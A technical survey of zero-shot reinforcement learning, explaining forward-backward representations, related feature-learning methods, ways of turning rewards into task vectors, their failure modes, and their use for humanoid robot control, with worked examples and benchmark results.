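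*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two drawbacks of successor features: the predefined features may miss something important, and even with good features the method doesn't directly produce the best policy for an arbitrary new reward. Software can learn the features so that a designer doesn't have to choose them, but *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that the transfer guarantees still assume one shared set of features can express future rewards.

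## Forward-backward representations: preparing for rewards not yet known

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposed *forward-backward (FB) representations*, which learn features and policies together from data without rewards, so no designer has to choose the features in advance. The operator then gives the trained agent a new reward through a task vector, z. Researchers call such policies *behavioral foundation models*.

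### Counting future visits

The successor representation counts visits to individual states, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously, so it almost never returns to exactly the same state. The *successor measure* therefore counts visits to regions of states:

M^π(s, a, X) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ₊₁ is in X | s, a, π)

This is the discounted number of times the agent will be in region X if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. For a robot dog, X might be all the states in which its body tilts more than 20 degrees.

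If the number of states is finite, the Q-value for a reward r is, as before, the sum of these visits weighted by reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ M^π(s, a, s′) r(s′)

For a robot, the full measure is far too large to store. It also describes only one policy, while a new reward usually requires a different one.

### Two networks in place of a table

FB approximates the successor measure with two networks, for a whole family of policies π_z. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector. The backward network B takes only a state. Each produces a list of d numbers, and training adjusts them so that

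M^π_z(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′)

where ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. F describes where the agent will go, and B describes how a state can be reached. Their product is large when the agent will visit s′ often compared with how often s′ appears in the data. Schaul and colleagues split goal-reaching values into two lists in a similar way.

Putting this into the formula for the Q-value gives

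Q(s, a) = Σ F(s, a, z)·B(s′) ρ(s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z)·z_r, with z_r = E[B(s′) r(s′)]

F comes out of the sum because it doesn't depend on s′. The remaining factor, z_r, is the task vector for the reward r. It is the average of B(s′) r(s′) over the states in the data.

The formula gives the value of every policy in the family, but the operator needs the best policy. FB defines π_z as the policy that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. When z = z_r, this product is the policy's own Q-value for r, so the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value. No other action in any state would raise its return, so it is optimal.

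The proof assumes that the two networks reproduce the successor measure exactly, which would take infinitely many dimensions in a continuous world. Touati and Ollivier also prove a bound for inexact networks. If F·B differs from M/ρ by at most ε on average, the agent loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a largest reward of 1 and an average error of 0.1, the agent could lose up to 3 points.

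### Changing the reward in the three-state world

In the three-state world, B can record which state the agent is in, so that B(s0) = (1, 0, 0), B(s1) = (0, 1, 0) and B(s2) = (0, 0, 1). If each state makes up a third of the data, F is three times the expected number of visits, because the formula divides by ρ.

For a reward of 1 in s1 and 0 elsewhere, the average of B(s′) r(s′) is z = (0, 1/3, 0). If the operator moves the reward to s2, z becomes (0, 0, 1/3). The table shows F and the Q-values in s0 for both rewards.

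| First action | F, reward in s1 | Q-value | F, reward in s2 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | (3, 27, 0) | 9 | (3, 0, 27) | 9 |
| a1 | (0, 30, 0) | 10 | (0, 30, 0) | 0 |
| a2 | (0, 0, 30) | 0 | (0, 0, 30) | 10 |

With the same network weights, the agent takes a1 for the first reward and a2 for the second. Its values for a0 are also correct, because in FB the policy that F describes changes with z. The successor-feature agent with one stored policy incorrectly gave a0 a value of 0 after the same change of reward.

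The same networks handle the reward on which the two hand-chosen features failed in the previous section, which was 1 in s0, 0.8 in s1 and 0 in s2. The task vector is about (0.33, 0.27, 0), and a0 has a value of 10 while a1 has a value of 8, so the agent correctly stays in s0. This works because B has as many numbers as the world has states. A robot's B has far fewer numbers than its world has states, so it will not be able to represent some rewards.

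### Training without rewards

The training data are single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. They can come from an existing dataset, or the agent can collect them by following its own policies for random task vectors.

Each round of training begins by sampling task vectors z. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) chose half of them as random directions and set the other half to B(s) for random states s in the data, which makes reaching s the task. Each z corresponds to a reward, which *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives as a weighted sum of the numbers in B(s), with weights that depend on z. The agent therefore practices on many rewards, although the data contain none.

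The software then adjusts F and B to reduce this loss:

L = E[(F(sₜ, aₜ, z)·B(s′) − γ F̄(sₜ₊₁, π_z(sₜ₊₁), z)·B̄(s′))²] − 2 E[F(sₜ, aₜ, z)·B(sₜ₊₁)]

Here s′ is a state drawn separately from the data, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks that stay fixed during the adjustment. The first term compares predictions from two successive steps. The expected visits to s′ from now on should equal γ times those expected from the next step on, unless the next state is s′. The second term accounts for that exception by raising the prediction for the state the agent reached.

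In the three-state world, for example, with z set for s1, the correct product F·B for action a1 and state s1 is 30. Once the agent is in s1, the product is also 30, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives 27. The first term alone would lower the prediction to 27 and, over many updates, to zero. The second term adds 3 for the immediate arrival in s1 (one visit divided by a share of one third), which brings the prediction back to 30.

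This loss uses *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects a prediction using a later prediction. It can be computed from states drawn from the data, without an explicit formula for ρ. Every step provides information because it leads to some state.

Another term keeps the numbers in B at a standard size and uncorrelated with one another. Without it, training could double B and halve F, and their product would stay the same. In the three-state world, this term would multiply B by about 1.7 and divide F by the same amount, leaving the Q-values unchanged.

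Finally, the software improves the policy. If there are only a few actions, it can compare F(s, a, z)·z for all of them. For a robot's continuous actions, Touati and colleagues train a separate policy network to choose actions that make this product high. The new policy leads to different future states, so F has to change again, and the cycle repeats. In Touati and colleagues' tests, training took a million rounds. Zheng and colleagues show that the usual proof of convergence fails because F and the policy depend on each other.

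### Giving the trained agent a reward

At run time, the software scores a sample of states from the training data with the new reward, averages B(s) times the score to get z, and passes z to the policy at every step. To change the objective, the operator scores the same states with another reward.

The sample has to resemble the training data. Suppose the operator of the three-state world sets a reward of 0.6 in s1 and 0.7 in s2, but half of the sampled states are s1 and only a quarter are s2. The average is z = (0, 0.3, 0.175) instead of (0, 0.2, 0.233), so the agent goes to s1 and earns 6, although it could have earned 7 in s2. The error comes entirely from the sample, which gives s1 too much weight, and the software would have to correct for this.

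Reaching a goal state is a special case in which the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The average is then B(goal) times the goal's share of the data. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the operator can leave out the share and set z = B(goal). For s1 this gives z = (0, 1, 0), which triples all the Q-values but leads to the same action.

Unlike an ordinary goal-conditioned policy, an FB agent can also receive a goal together with places to avoid. To keep a robot off a wet floor, the operator could use

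z = B(goal) − λ B(wet floor)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Touati and Ollivier tried this in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the game Ms. Pac-Man. They show example paths that reach the goal and avoid the forbidden places, but they don't report a success rate for this task.

The operator can also add two goals together to send the agent to the nearer one. Adding the Q-values for the two goals would give a different result. In the three-state world, the Q-values of a0, a1 and a2 are 9, 10 and 0 for s1 and 9, 0 and 10 for s2, which add up to 18, 10 and 10. An agent that acted on these sums would choose a0 forever and never reach either goal. With z = B(s1) + B(s2), F describes a policy that goes to one of the goals, so a1 and a2 both have a higher value than a0.

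If designers know which parts of the state future rewards will depend on, they can train B on those parts alone. In Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier gave B only the character's position, while F still received the screen images. The agent could then be given any reward that depended only on position, including one that isn't a weighted sum of the coordinates. But its operator could not reward anything else, such as moving slowly.

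### The first systematic test

Early tests of FB mostly involved reaching goals in a few environments. Touati and colleagues compared it with ten versions of successor features on 13 tasks in four simulated environments. One environment is a maze where a point has to reach 20 goals. The other three simulate a two-legged walker, a two-legged runner called Cheetah and a four-legged body, each with four tasks such as standing, running or jumping.

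The agents learned from three datasets, named RND, APS and Proto after the exploration algorithms that collected them. For each task outside the maze, the researchers then gave the agents the rewards of 10,000 states, and the agents had to perform the task without further training. For comparison, the researchers trained TD3, an established algorithm, separately for each task on the same data with rewards included.

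FB reached 81 percent of TD3's performance on average, and 85 percent on the RND dataset. The 85 percent may be slightly high because the researchers had also used RND data, with the walker, to tune the settings for all the methods. The best version of successor features reached 74 percent. No other method did well consistently across tasks and datasets.

FB's performance depended heavily on the data. The table gives its average score in each environment, calculated from the paper's results for individual tasks. The maximum score is 1,000.

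| Environment | RND data | APS data | Proto data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 710 | 410 | 326 |
| Walker | 654 | 600 | 666 |
| Cheetah | 513 | 583 | 504 |
| Four-legged body | 606 | 690 | 222 |

TD3 also did badly on the four-legged tasks with Proto data, so the problem was at least partly the data. A high percentage of TD3's performance therefore doesn't guarantee useful behavior. If TD3 can barely make the body stand, an FB agent could match it and still fall over. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also identifies data coverage and the number of dimensions d as the factors that determine the quality of FB in practice.

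It is also unclear how much the learned features contributed in some environments. With the four-legged body, successor features based on an untrained network with random weights averaged 685, 695 and 223 on the three datasets, at least as high as FB on each. But in the maze, the same method scored no more than 27.

Touati and colleagues suggest why several methods failed in the maze. Horizontal and vertical coordinates already describe a point's position, so a network that only has to reconstruct or predict the state can do so without learning other features. A weighted sum of the two coordinates always increases in one direction, so it can reward going as far right as possible but not stopping in the middle of a room.

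All four environments were deterministic and small compared with real robotics problems. Two later methods, FB-CPR (introduced in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025) and BFM-Zero, applied FB to humanoid bodies.

### Other ways to learn the features

FB learns its features by predicting visits under policies for many rewards. Several alternatives keep the task vector but learn the features differently.

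**Laplacian features** came second in the 2023 comparison. Training makes the features similar for successive states while keeping them varied overall. On a ring of places, for example, this produces the sine and cosine of each place's angle. These two numbers are enough for an agent to reach any place on the ring by the shortest route, because a weighted sum of them can peak at any chosen angle. The features depend on how the recorded agent moved, not on what other policies would do.

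*Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (Park, Kreiman and Levine, 2024) introduces **HILP**, which learns features for each state so that the straight-line distance between two states' features matches the smallest number of steps between the states. It then trains a policy to move in every direction through this feature space. To reach a goal, the agent moves toward the goal's features. For other rewards, linear regression finds the direction that fits best. Straight-line distance is the same in both directions, so HILP can only approximate worlds like the three-state one, where an agent can go from s0 to s1 in one step but can never return.

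**Proto successor measures** rely on the fact that visits obey linear equations whatever the agent does. In the three-state world, the discounted visits to the three states always add up to 10. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, prove that every policy's successor measure is therefore a fixed term plus a weighted sum of basic functions, and that only the weights differ between policies. For a new reward, the software looks for the weights that give the highest return without implying a negative number of visits. The functions depend only on how the world responds to actions, whereas FB learns its features along with policies for particular task vectors. According to *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), proto successor measures relax the assumption that rewards are linear in the features but require a fixed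 collection of policies.

**TD-JEPA** (2025) predicts future features instead of visits to states. Its predictor estimates the agent's successor features from the current features, an action and a task vector z. TD-JEPA trains the features and the predictor together to make this prediction, then finds z for a new reward by linear regression.

**Regularized latent dynamics prediction** separates learning the features from learning the policies. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) first train a network to predict the features of the next few states from the current features and the recorded actions. They then freeze the features and train the policies much as FB does. Prediction alone tends to make the features of different states too similar, because a network that gave every state the same features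 would make no errors. An additional loss term keeps the features varied.

This method learns its features only from recorded actions, so wrong guesses about actions missing from the data can't distort them. FB has to make such guesses whenever its policy chooses an action that the recorded agent never tried. This difference matters most when the data cover a narrow range of behavior. On such data, Jajoo and colleagues' method outperformed FB, HILP and proto successor measures on five of six tasks.

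## Where an agent prepared for any reward falls short

An FB agent is guaranteed to act optimally for every reward only if its two networks reproduce the successor measure exactly. Real networks never do, and errors can enter at every stage, from when the designer chooses the vector length to when an operator supplies a reward. Almost all the evidence about these errors comes from simulated bodies, mazes and robot arms.

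### Vectors that are too short

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact FB representation needs at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. The three-state world has nine such pairs. Three numbers were enough in the previous section only because the rewards there did not depend on the action. A robot has infinitely many pairs, so no finite vector can be exact.

With a shorter vector, the predicted values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. If B in the three-state world recorded only s1 and s2, like the hand-chosen features that failed earlier, the predicted value of a reward given only in s0 would be 0, no matter how large the reward was.

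This worst-case result proves that such rewards exist, but not that an operator is likely to ask for one. A wrong value also does harm only if it changes which action looks best. In the tests by Touati and colleagues, FB reached 81 percent of TD3's performance with vectors far too short to be exact.

A longer vector doesn't reliably help. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained HILP agents with vectors of different lengths in a medium-sized ant maze. The success rate was 74 percent with 50-number vectors, 9 percent with 500 and 22 percent with 1,000.

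### A training target that moves

The usual proof that value learning converges shows that each round of updates reduces the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, repeated updates therefore lead to the same answer from any starting point.

That proof fails for FB because F and the policy depend on each other. A tiny change in F can switch the policy from a1 to a2, which completely changes the visits that F should predict, so the gap can grow. Training may still succeed, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether FB settles.

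FB was also trained for 100,000 steps in the three-state world, using the exact successor measure to compute the error. The error in the predicted visits (divided by each state-action pair's share of the data) leveled off at about 0.04 instead of approaching zero. The learned policies still diverged from the best ones by only about 0.01, so the flaw hardly affected behavior in this small world.

Their alternative, one-step FB, predicts only the visits of the policy that recorded the data, so F no longer needs z as an input and its target stops moving. The agent still takes the action with the highest F(s, a)·z. In the three-state world, all the measured errors fell to one ten-millionth or less within 40,000 steps. These errors measure how well the method predicts the recorded policy, so they don't show that it acts better than FB.

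One-step FB can choose worse actions than exact FB because it values each action as if the agent would then return to the recorded behavior. With the earlier reward of 1 in s0, 0.8 in s1 and 0 in s2, exact FB stays in s0 and earns 10. If the recorded agent chose at random, it would soon leave s0, so one-step FB values a0 at only 4.9 and a1 at 8. It therefore goes to s1 and earns 8.

On larger problems, one-step FB often did better than FB anyway. Out of a maximum of 1,000, it averaged 645 on the four-legged body, compared with 246 for FB, and 378 on Cheetah, compared with 271. It did worse on the walker, scoring 379 to FB's 400, and in an ant maze with teleporters, where its success rate was 11 percent to FB's 16. On the other OGBench tasks it beat FB by 1 to 5 points, often less than the variation between training runs. The paper gives the average improvement over FB as both 24 percent and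 a factor of 1.4.

The large gain on the four-legged body may partly reflect a weak result for FB. Touati and colleagues' agents averaged 606 there on one dataset, and *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) reports 596 for FB. On the task with one cube, FB succeeded 2 percent of the time in Zheng and colleagues' tests and 50 percent in Nakshbandi and colleagues'. Zheng and colleagues rewrote every method and used the same settings across methods where possible, while Nakshbandi and colleagues tuned each method separately for each domain. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even when the tasks have the same name.

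### Rewards that lose their order in translation

Most methods use least squares to turn the operator's reward into a task vector z. They choose the z that minimizes the average squared difference between the real reward and the fitted reward, φ(s)·z, over a sample of states. FB averages B(s) times the reward, which amounts to the same kind of fit.

Least squares counts every sampled state equally, so common states dominate the fit. Suppose a delivery robot has only two features, "moving fast" and "carrying a load". Its operator most wants it to do both at once, but it rarely did so in the data.

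| Situation | Share of sample | Reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, empty | 49.5% | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Standing, loaded | 49.5% | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| Fast, loaded | 1% | 1 | 0.52 |

The fitted reward for moving fast with a load is the sum of the other two fitted rewards, so no vector fits all three rewards. Least squares fits the two common situations almost perfectly but gets the rare one badly wrong. The robot then drives around empty, because that has the highest fitted reward. If the three situations were equally common, the fitted rewards would be 0.77, 0.07 and 0.83, and the robot would carry its load.

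Tu and colleagues derive a bound that explains why the order matters:

lost return ≤ ‖ΔM‖₁ × ‖Δr‖∞

Here Δr is the error in the fitted reward, and ΔM is the difference between the chosen policy's state visits and the best policy's. A badly fitted reward does no harm if it still sends the agent to the same states as the best policy would. Nobody knows the best policy's visits in advance, so the researchers use the order of the rewards as a substitute. They offer this as an empirical rule, without a proof.

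The BLS method starts from the least-squares vector z and divides the sampled states into a high-reward group and the rest. The high-reward group contains the states with the maximum reward for goal tasks, and the top 5 percent for other tasks. BLS then adjusts z in 500 small steps, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The steps raise the lowest fitted rewards in the high-reward group and reduce the highest ones in the other group, while a penalty keeps the fit close to the original. This took less than a second on OGBench and 1.4 seconds for a simulated humanoid.

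BLS raised the success rate of the HILP agents with 500 numbers from 9 to 80 percent. These agents therefore already had good policies that least squares had failed to select. The table shows average success rates in percent over nine OGBench environments for agents that received measurements instead of camera images.

| Features | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 |
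| FB | 40.8 | 44.8 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 |

BLS also made some agents worse. FB's success rate fell from 51.5 to 45.7 percent in a large ant maze where the data consisted of short fragments. On simulated bodies, BLS improved the average over four kinds of features on 18 of 20 tasks, but some individual results dropped sharply. When TD-JEPA had to move a point to the bottom right corner of a maze, its score fell from 192 to 74. The best penalty strength also depends on how rare high rewards are, so it needs tuning.

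If the operator wants a particular state, it may be better to skip the fit. With a simulated humanoid and 50 target poses, least squares succeeded 14 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when B(goal) was used directly as the task vector. BLS raised this to 52 percent.

### Searching for a better vector

The software can also improve the task vector z by trying it out. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods, which Sikchi and colleagues proposed in 2025. ReLA trains a small extra network to estimate the value of the part of the reward that the features can't express, then adjusts z to increase the total estimated value. LoLA samples vectors around the original one and lets the agent follow each for a fixed number of steps. It adds the pretrained network's estimate of later rewards to the rewards collected in those steps,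 then shifts the search toward the vectors with the highest totals.

Both methods keep the policy's weights fixed, but they need new experience with the reward, so they aren't strictly zero-shot. An operator of a physical robot would have to let it make some poor attempts first.

Asadulaev and colleagues' own method, ZOL, avoids these attempts. F and B predict how much more often a policy would visit each recorded state than that state appears in the data. ZOL weights the recorded rewards by these predictions to estimate the policy's return, then searches for a z with a higher estimated return.

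Tu and colleagues compared these methods with BLS on OGBench, giving ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes per task. Averaged over five kinds of features, least squares succeeded 28.7 percent of the time, ReLA 20.8, LoLA 27.7 and BLS 35.1. With so few episodes, ReLA and LoLA did no better than least squares alone. More episodes might have helped them, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method.

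ZOL, which was tested only with FB, averaged 40.2 percent compared with 40.8 for least squares, but the two methods differed widely on some tasks. ZOL raised success from 8 to 34 percent when the robot arm had to handle several objects in a scene, but lowered it from 70 to 52 percent in a medium ant maze.

Sparse-TD-JEPA changes the features before any reward arrives. In goal tasks, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled states may have a reward. Features unrelated to the goal can then match those few states by chance, and least squares gives them weight. The fitted reward becomes almost flat around the goal, so the agent has little reason to reach it exactly.

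Nakshbandi and colleagues therefore add a training penalty on the sum of the absolute values of a state's features. The feature vector has a fixed Euclidean length, so the network can't reduce the penalty by shrinking all the features, and instead learns to describe each state with fewer, larger numbers. With the penalty, average success on OGBench rose from 38.0 to 48.4 percent, and the average score on simulated bodies rose from 661 to 714. In most environments, the fitted reward also tracked the distance to the goal, or the real reward, more closely.

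### Practicing on the wrong tasks

Even the correct task vector helps little if the policy learned little from training on similar vectors. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* examines the common practice of choosing the directions of training vectors at random.

An agent's body and surroundings limit what it can do, so its possible behaviors may differ along only a few directions in a space of 50 or 1,000 dimensions. A random vector is nearly at right angles to those few directions, and under the corresponding reward, good and bad behavior earn almost the same return. The paper proves that the average variance in return between policies is

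(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where each λ measures how much behavior varies along one direction. If behavior varies in five directions with a variance of 1 in each, the average is 0.1 with 50 dimensions and 0.005 with 1,000. Random errors in training can easily hide such a small difference.

The remedy is to take practice tasks from the data. The software picks a random stretch of a recording, adds up its discounted features and scales the resulting vector to length 1. Of all vectors of that length, this one gives the stretch the highest return. The software then fits a probability distribution to many such vectors and draws new practice tasks from it.

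With 50 dimensions, the new method improved performance by an average of 20 percent across three simulated bodies and several ways of learning features. With 750 or 1,000 dimensions, agents trained on random vectors almost completely failed on the cheetah and walker, while the new method remained fairly stable. Mixing random tasks back into training generally made the new method perform worse.

The gain over standard FB may be smaller because Touati and colleagues already took half of their practice vectors from states in the data. The remedy also directs practice toward what the recorded agent did, so the agent gets little practice at movements that are possible but rare in the recordings, even though an operator could want one of them.

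### Actions missing from the data

All the repairs so far assume that the data show what the agent needs to know. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) removed every movement to the left from a maze dataset, then asked agents to reach two goals. The remaining data contained enough information to reach both, but FB reached neither.

The failure starts in FB's training target, which uses the action that the current policy would take next. The policy chooses actions with high predicted values, and some of those predictions are too high. Later training corrects an overestimate only if the action appears in the data; otherwise, the error remains and spreads to the values of earlier states. In experiments, predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, even though the agents performed poorly. An operator therefore can't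 treat a high predicted value as a sign that the agent will do well.

VC-FB and MC-FB modify FB to make its predictions more cautious. VC-FB lowers the predicted value of actions outside the data for many task vectors at once, while MC-FB lowers the predicted visits that follow such actions. On datasets of only 100,000 steps, FB scored 99 on average, MC-FB 136 and VC-FB 148. On the full datasets the scores were close, with FB at 256, MC-FB at 271 and VC-FB at 267. None of the three did well on 100,000 steps of random movement.

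FB performed even worse when trained on data from agents that had practiced a single task. It reached only 10 percent of the performance of CQL, a conventional algorithm trained on the same data with the rewards included. VC-FB reached roughly two thirds of CQL's performance.

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that caution alone doesn't fully solve the problem. Both FB and MC-FB sometimes predicted a negative number of visits, which is impossible. Their method, BREEZE, estimates the value of a state using only actions in the data. A diffusion model, a network that can represent several distinct good actions, then proposes actions similar to the recorded ones, and the agent takes the one with the highest predicted value.

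Trained on 100,000 steps from one walker dataset, BREEZE scored 525, compared with 264 for FB and 350 for VC-FB. With the four-legged body on another dataset, it scored 181, slightly below FB's 198. These are the best scores at any point in training. An operator who doesn't yet know the test rewards couldn't pick that point, and so should expect somewhat lower scores. BREEZE also needs more computation to choose each action.

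### Objectives that no reward can express

An operator might want a robot to spend equal time in every room. A reward gives the same number for a room on the first visit and the hundredth, so it can't reflect whether the robot has already spent enough time there. This objective depends on the whole pattern of visits, but a return is only the sum of the rewards for each visit.

In *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026), Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues reduce the problem to one state with two actions, where the aim is to use both actions equally often. No reward makes this even mix better than every other policy. If one action has a higher reward, the best policy always takes it. If the rewards are equal, every policy is equally good, and a forward-backward (FB) agent may settle on one action and repeat it.

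Soft FB adds a bonus for random behavior during training. The direction of z still represents a reward, but its length controls how random the policy is, from completely random actions at length 0 to nearly predictable ones close to length 1. The researchers prove that for any smooth objective based on visits, some z comes as close as desired to the best result. The proof assumes exact networks, which may need vectors with infinitely many entries, and it doesn't give a formula for finding z.

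In practice, the software tries 1,024 random vectors, predicts the visits each would produce and keeps the best, which works only if the predictions are good. In a simple test where the agent picks one point on a plane and stays there, FB scored 0.37 for covering the plane evenly and Soft FB scored 0.49. Adding a separate generative model to predict visits raised Soft FB's score to 0.90 but left FB's at 0.37, so even coverage in this test needed both Soft FB's random policies and the extra model.

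The improvement in covering states was smaller on simulated bodies. Bagatella and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is higher when visits are more spread out. With the extra model, the walker's entropy over states and actions together rose from 9.9 for FB to 18.0 for Soft FB. But entropy over states alone rose only from 12.6 to 14.0, so most of the improvement came from more random actions. In the maze, the increase in entropy over states was within the margin of error.

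### The kinds of reward that work

Nakshbandi and colleagues tested nine methods on the same tasks, so their results can be compared across kinds of reward. The table shows four of them. The first three rows are scores out of 1,000, and the others are success rates in percent. "Navigate", "stitch" and "explore" refer to direct, fragmentary and very noisy recordings.

| Task | FB | HILP | TD-JEPA | Sparse-TD-JEPA |
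|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 812 | 796 | 785 | 814 |
| Four-legged body | 596 | 695 | 691 | 801 |
| Point in a maze | 513 | 371 | 479 | 523 |
| Medium ant maze, navigate | 73 | 84 | 70 | 85 |
| Large ant maze, stitch | 50 | 12 | 41 | 56 |
| Medium ant maze, explore | 52 | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| One cube | 50 | 74 | 34 | 46 |
| Two cubes | 3 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 5 | 3 | 16 | 22 |

Such an agent does best with rewards based on how a body moves. Standing and walking depend on quantities such as height and speed, which vary throughout the data, so many sampled states help the software find the right vector. In Tu and colleagues' tests with a simulated walker, FB scored 938 for standing and 921 for walking.

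The agent performs less consistently when the reward is for reaching one particular place, because only a few sampled states carry the reward. Success also depends heavily on how well the features suit the recordings. HILP, which learns its features from distances between states, did very well on direct recordings but failed almost completely on noisy ones.

No method in the table did well on two cubes or the button puzzle, where the agent has to get several objects into the right positions. If the operator has a goal state for such a task, a goal-conditioned policy may be the better choice. Tu and colleagues trained one with HILP. Its average success rate was 38 percent, close to the 39 percent for HILP with BLS, but it did better on two cubes and on the scene with several objects.

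Agents can score very differently on two very similar rewards. With least squares, Tu and colleagues' HILP agents scored 961 when rewarded for moving a point to the top left corner of a maze, and 2 when rewarded for moving it to the bottom right.

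## Prompting humanoid robots with rewards, poses and motions

Task vectors work best for rewards about how a body moves, so they suit humanoid robots. But plain FB works poorly on humanoids. A humanoid that explores without guidance mostly falls over, so it collects little useful data. FB's training also does little to favor the behaviors people are likely to want. According to *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, FB then tends to collapse to a few policies that do poorly on the tasks of interest.

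### Learning from recordings of people

FB-CPR, the method that paper introduced in 2025, adds motion capture data to FB. Its training set contains 8,902 recordings of people, about 29 hours in total. The recordings show how the body moved but not what commands would make a simulated body move the same way. For each recording, FB-CPR averages B(s) over the frames to get a task vector for that motion.

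Another network, the discriminator, takes a state and a task vector and estimates the probability D that the state came from the recording with that vector rather than from an agent following the vector. The agent earns an extra reward of log(D/(1 − D)). If the discriminator rates the two sources as equally likely, D is 0.5 and the extra reward is 0. If it assigns an 80 percent probability to the agent, D is 0.2 and the extra reward is about −1.4.

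Training adjusts the policy toward actions with a high value of

F(s, a, z)·z + αQ_D(s, a, z)

where Q_D is the expected sum of future extra rewards and α sets how much resemblance to the recordings counts. Both parts matter. Without F·z, the agent did worse on rewards and at copying motions. When the researchers hid the task vector from the discriminator, so that any human-like movement would satisfy it, the agent copied motions less accurately but did about as well on rewards.

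The agent also has to practice in the simulator. When the researchers trained an offline version of FB on all 30 million steps that an FB-CPR agent had recorded, it performed much worse than FB-CPR.

The table compares FB-CPR with agents trained separately for each reward, pose or motion. The agents control a simulated human figure with 23 powered joints. The larger model has 288 million parameters, compared with 25 million for the smaller one.

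| Test | FB-CPR | Larger FB-CPR | Separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 rewards, average return | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| 50 poses, success rate | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| 990 motions outside training, success rate | 83% | 84% | 94% |

The smaller model reached 73.4 percent of the specialists' performance, averaged over all categories. The comparison slightly disadvantages FB-CPR on rewards and poses, because the specialists' scores there are the best of five training runs, while FB-CPR's are averages.

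Fifty people also compared video clips of FB-CPR and TD3, the specialist for rewards and poses. They judged the two to have carried out the reward tasks about equally often, even though TD3 earned far more reward. They found FB-CPR more human-looking in 83 percent of the reward tasks and TD3 in 4 percent. For poses, the figures were 69 and 6 percent.

A reward for moving forward usually doesn't specify what the arms should do. A policy trained with TD3 can flail its arms if that increases the reward, while FB-CPR defaults to the humanlike movement it learned from recordings. The operator therefore doesn't have to describe every detail, but the behavior is also biased toward the recordings when the operator wants something else. For example, FB-CPR struggled with movements on the ground, which are far from most of its training motions.

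### Preparing the policy for a real robot

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, which has 29 powered joints. It used 40 recordings of human motion, totaling 2.4 hours, converted to the robot's proportions.

A simulator provides the robot's exact height off the ground and speed, but the G1's sensors don't measure these directly. The policy therefore receives joint angles, joint speeds, the body's rotation speed and the direction of gravity, plus a four-step history of these measurements and its own actions. F, B and the other networks that guide training receive the full simulated state, because the robot doesn't need these networks to choose its actions.

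The researchers also varied the simulated physics so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real robot. They changed the mass of each body part by up to 5 percent and shifted the center of mass by up to 2 centimeters. They varied friction, added sensor noise and pushed the simulated robot.

Training also included penalties for joints near their limits, abrupt changes in action, collisions between body parts, and slipping or badly angled feet. In simulation, these penalties made little difference to scores, and some scores were higher without them. On the real robot, a policy trained without them was highly unstable. An operator therefore can't rely on simulated scores alone to judge whether a policy is safe to run.

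Prompting with a new reward changes z but leaves the penalties at the weights they had in training, so a carelessly written reward can't remove them. The operator can't strengthen them either, for instance to reduce slipping near a person. The penalties also aren't hard limits, because training balanced them against the task.

### One policy, three kinds of prompt

The G1 policy accepts a reward, a pose or a motion, because B can turn each of them into the same kind of vector.

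| Prompt | What the operator supplies | How the software computes z |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A rule that scores stored states | Averages B(s) times the score over 400,000 states |
| Pose | A target body position with zero speed | Applies B to the pose |
| Motion | A sequence of body positions | Adds up B over the next few frames, again at every step |

When the prompt is a reward or a pose, z can stay the same for the whole run, but for a motion it changes continually as the robot moves through the sequence.

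Li and colleagues first measured how much the preparations for hardware had reduced performance by comparing the policy with an idealized version that received the full simulated state and was trained and run without varied physics. The deployable policy's error was 2.5 percent higher for motions and 10.7 percent higher for poses. On 24 rewards, however, its average return was 25.86 percent lower, at 222 compared with 299 out of a possible 500. The researchers think this is partly because many of the rewards are zero for a near miss.

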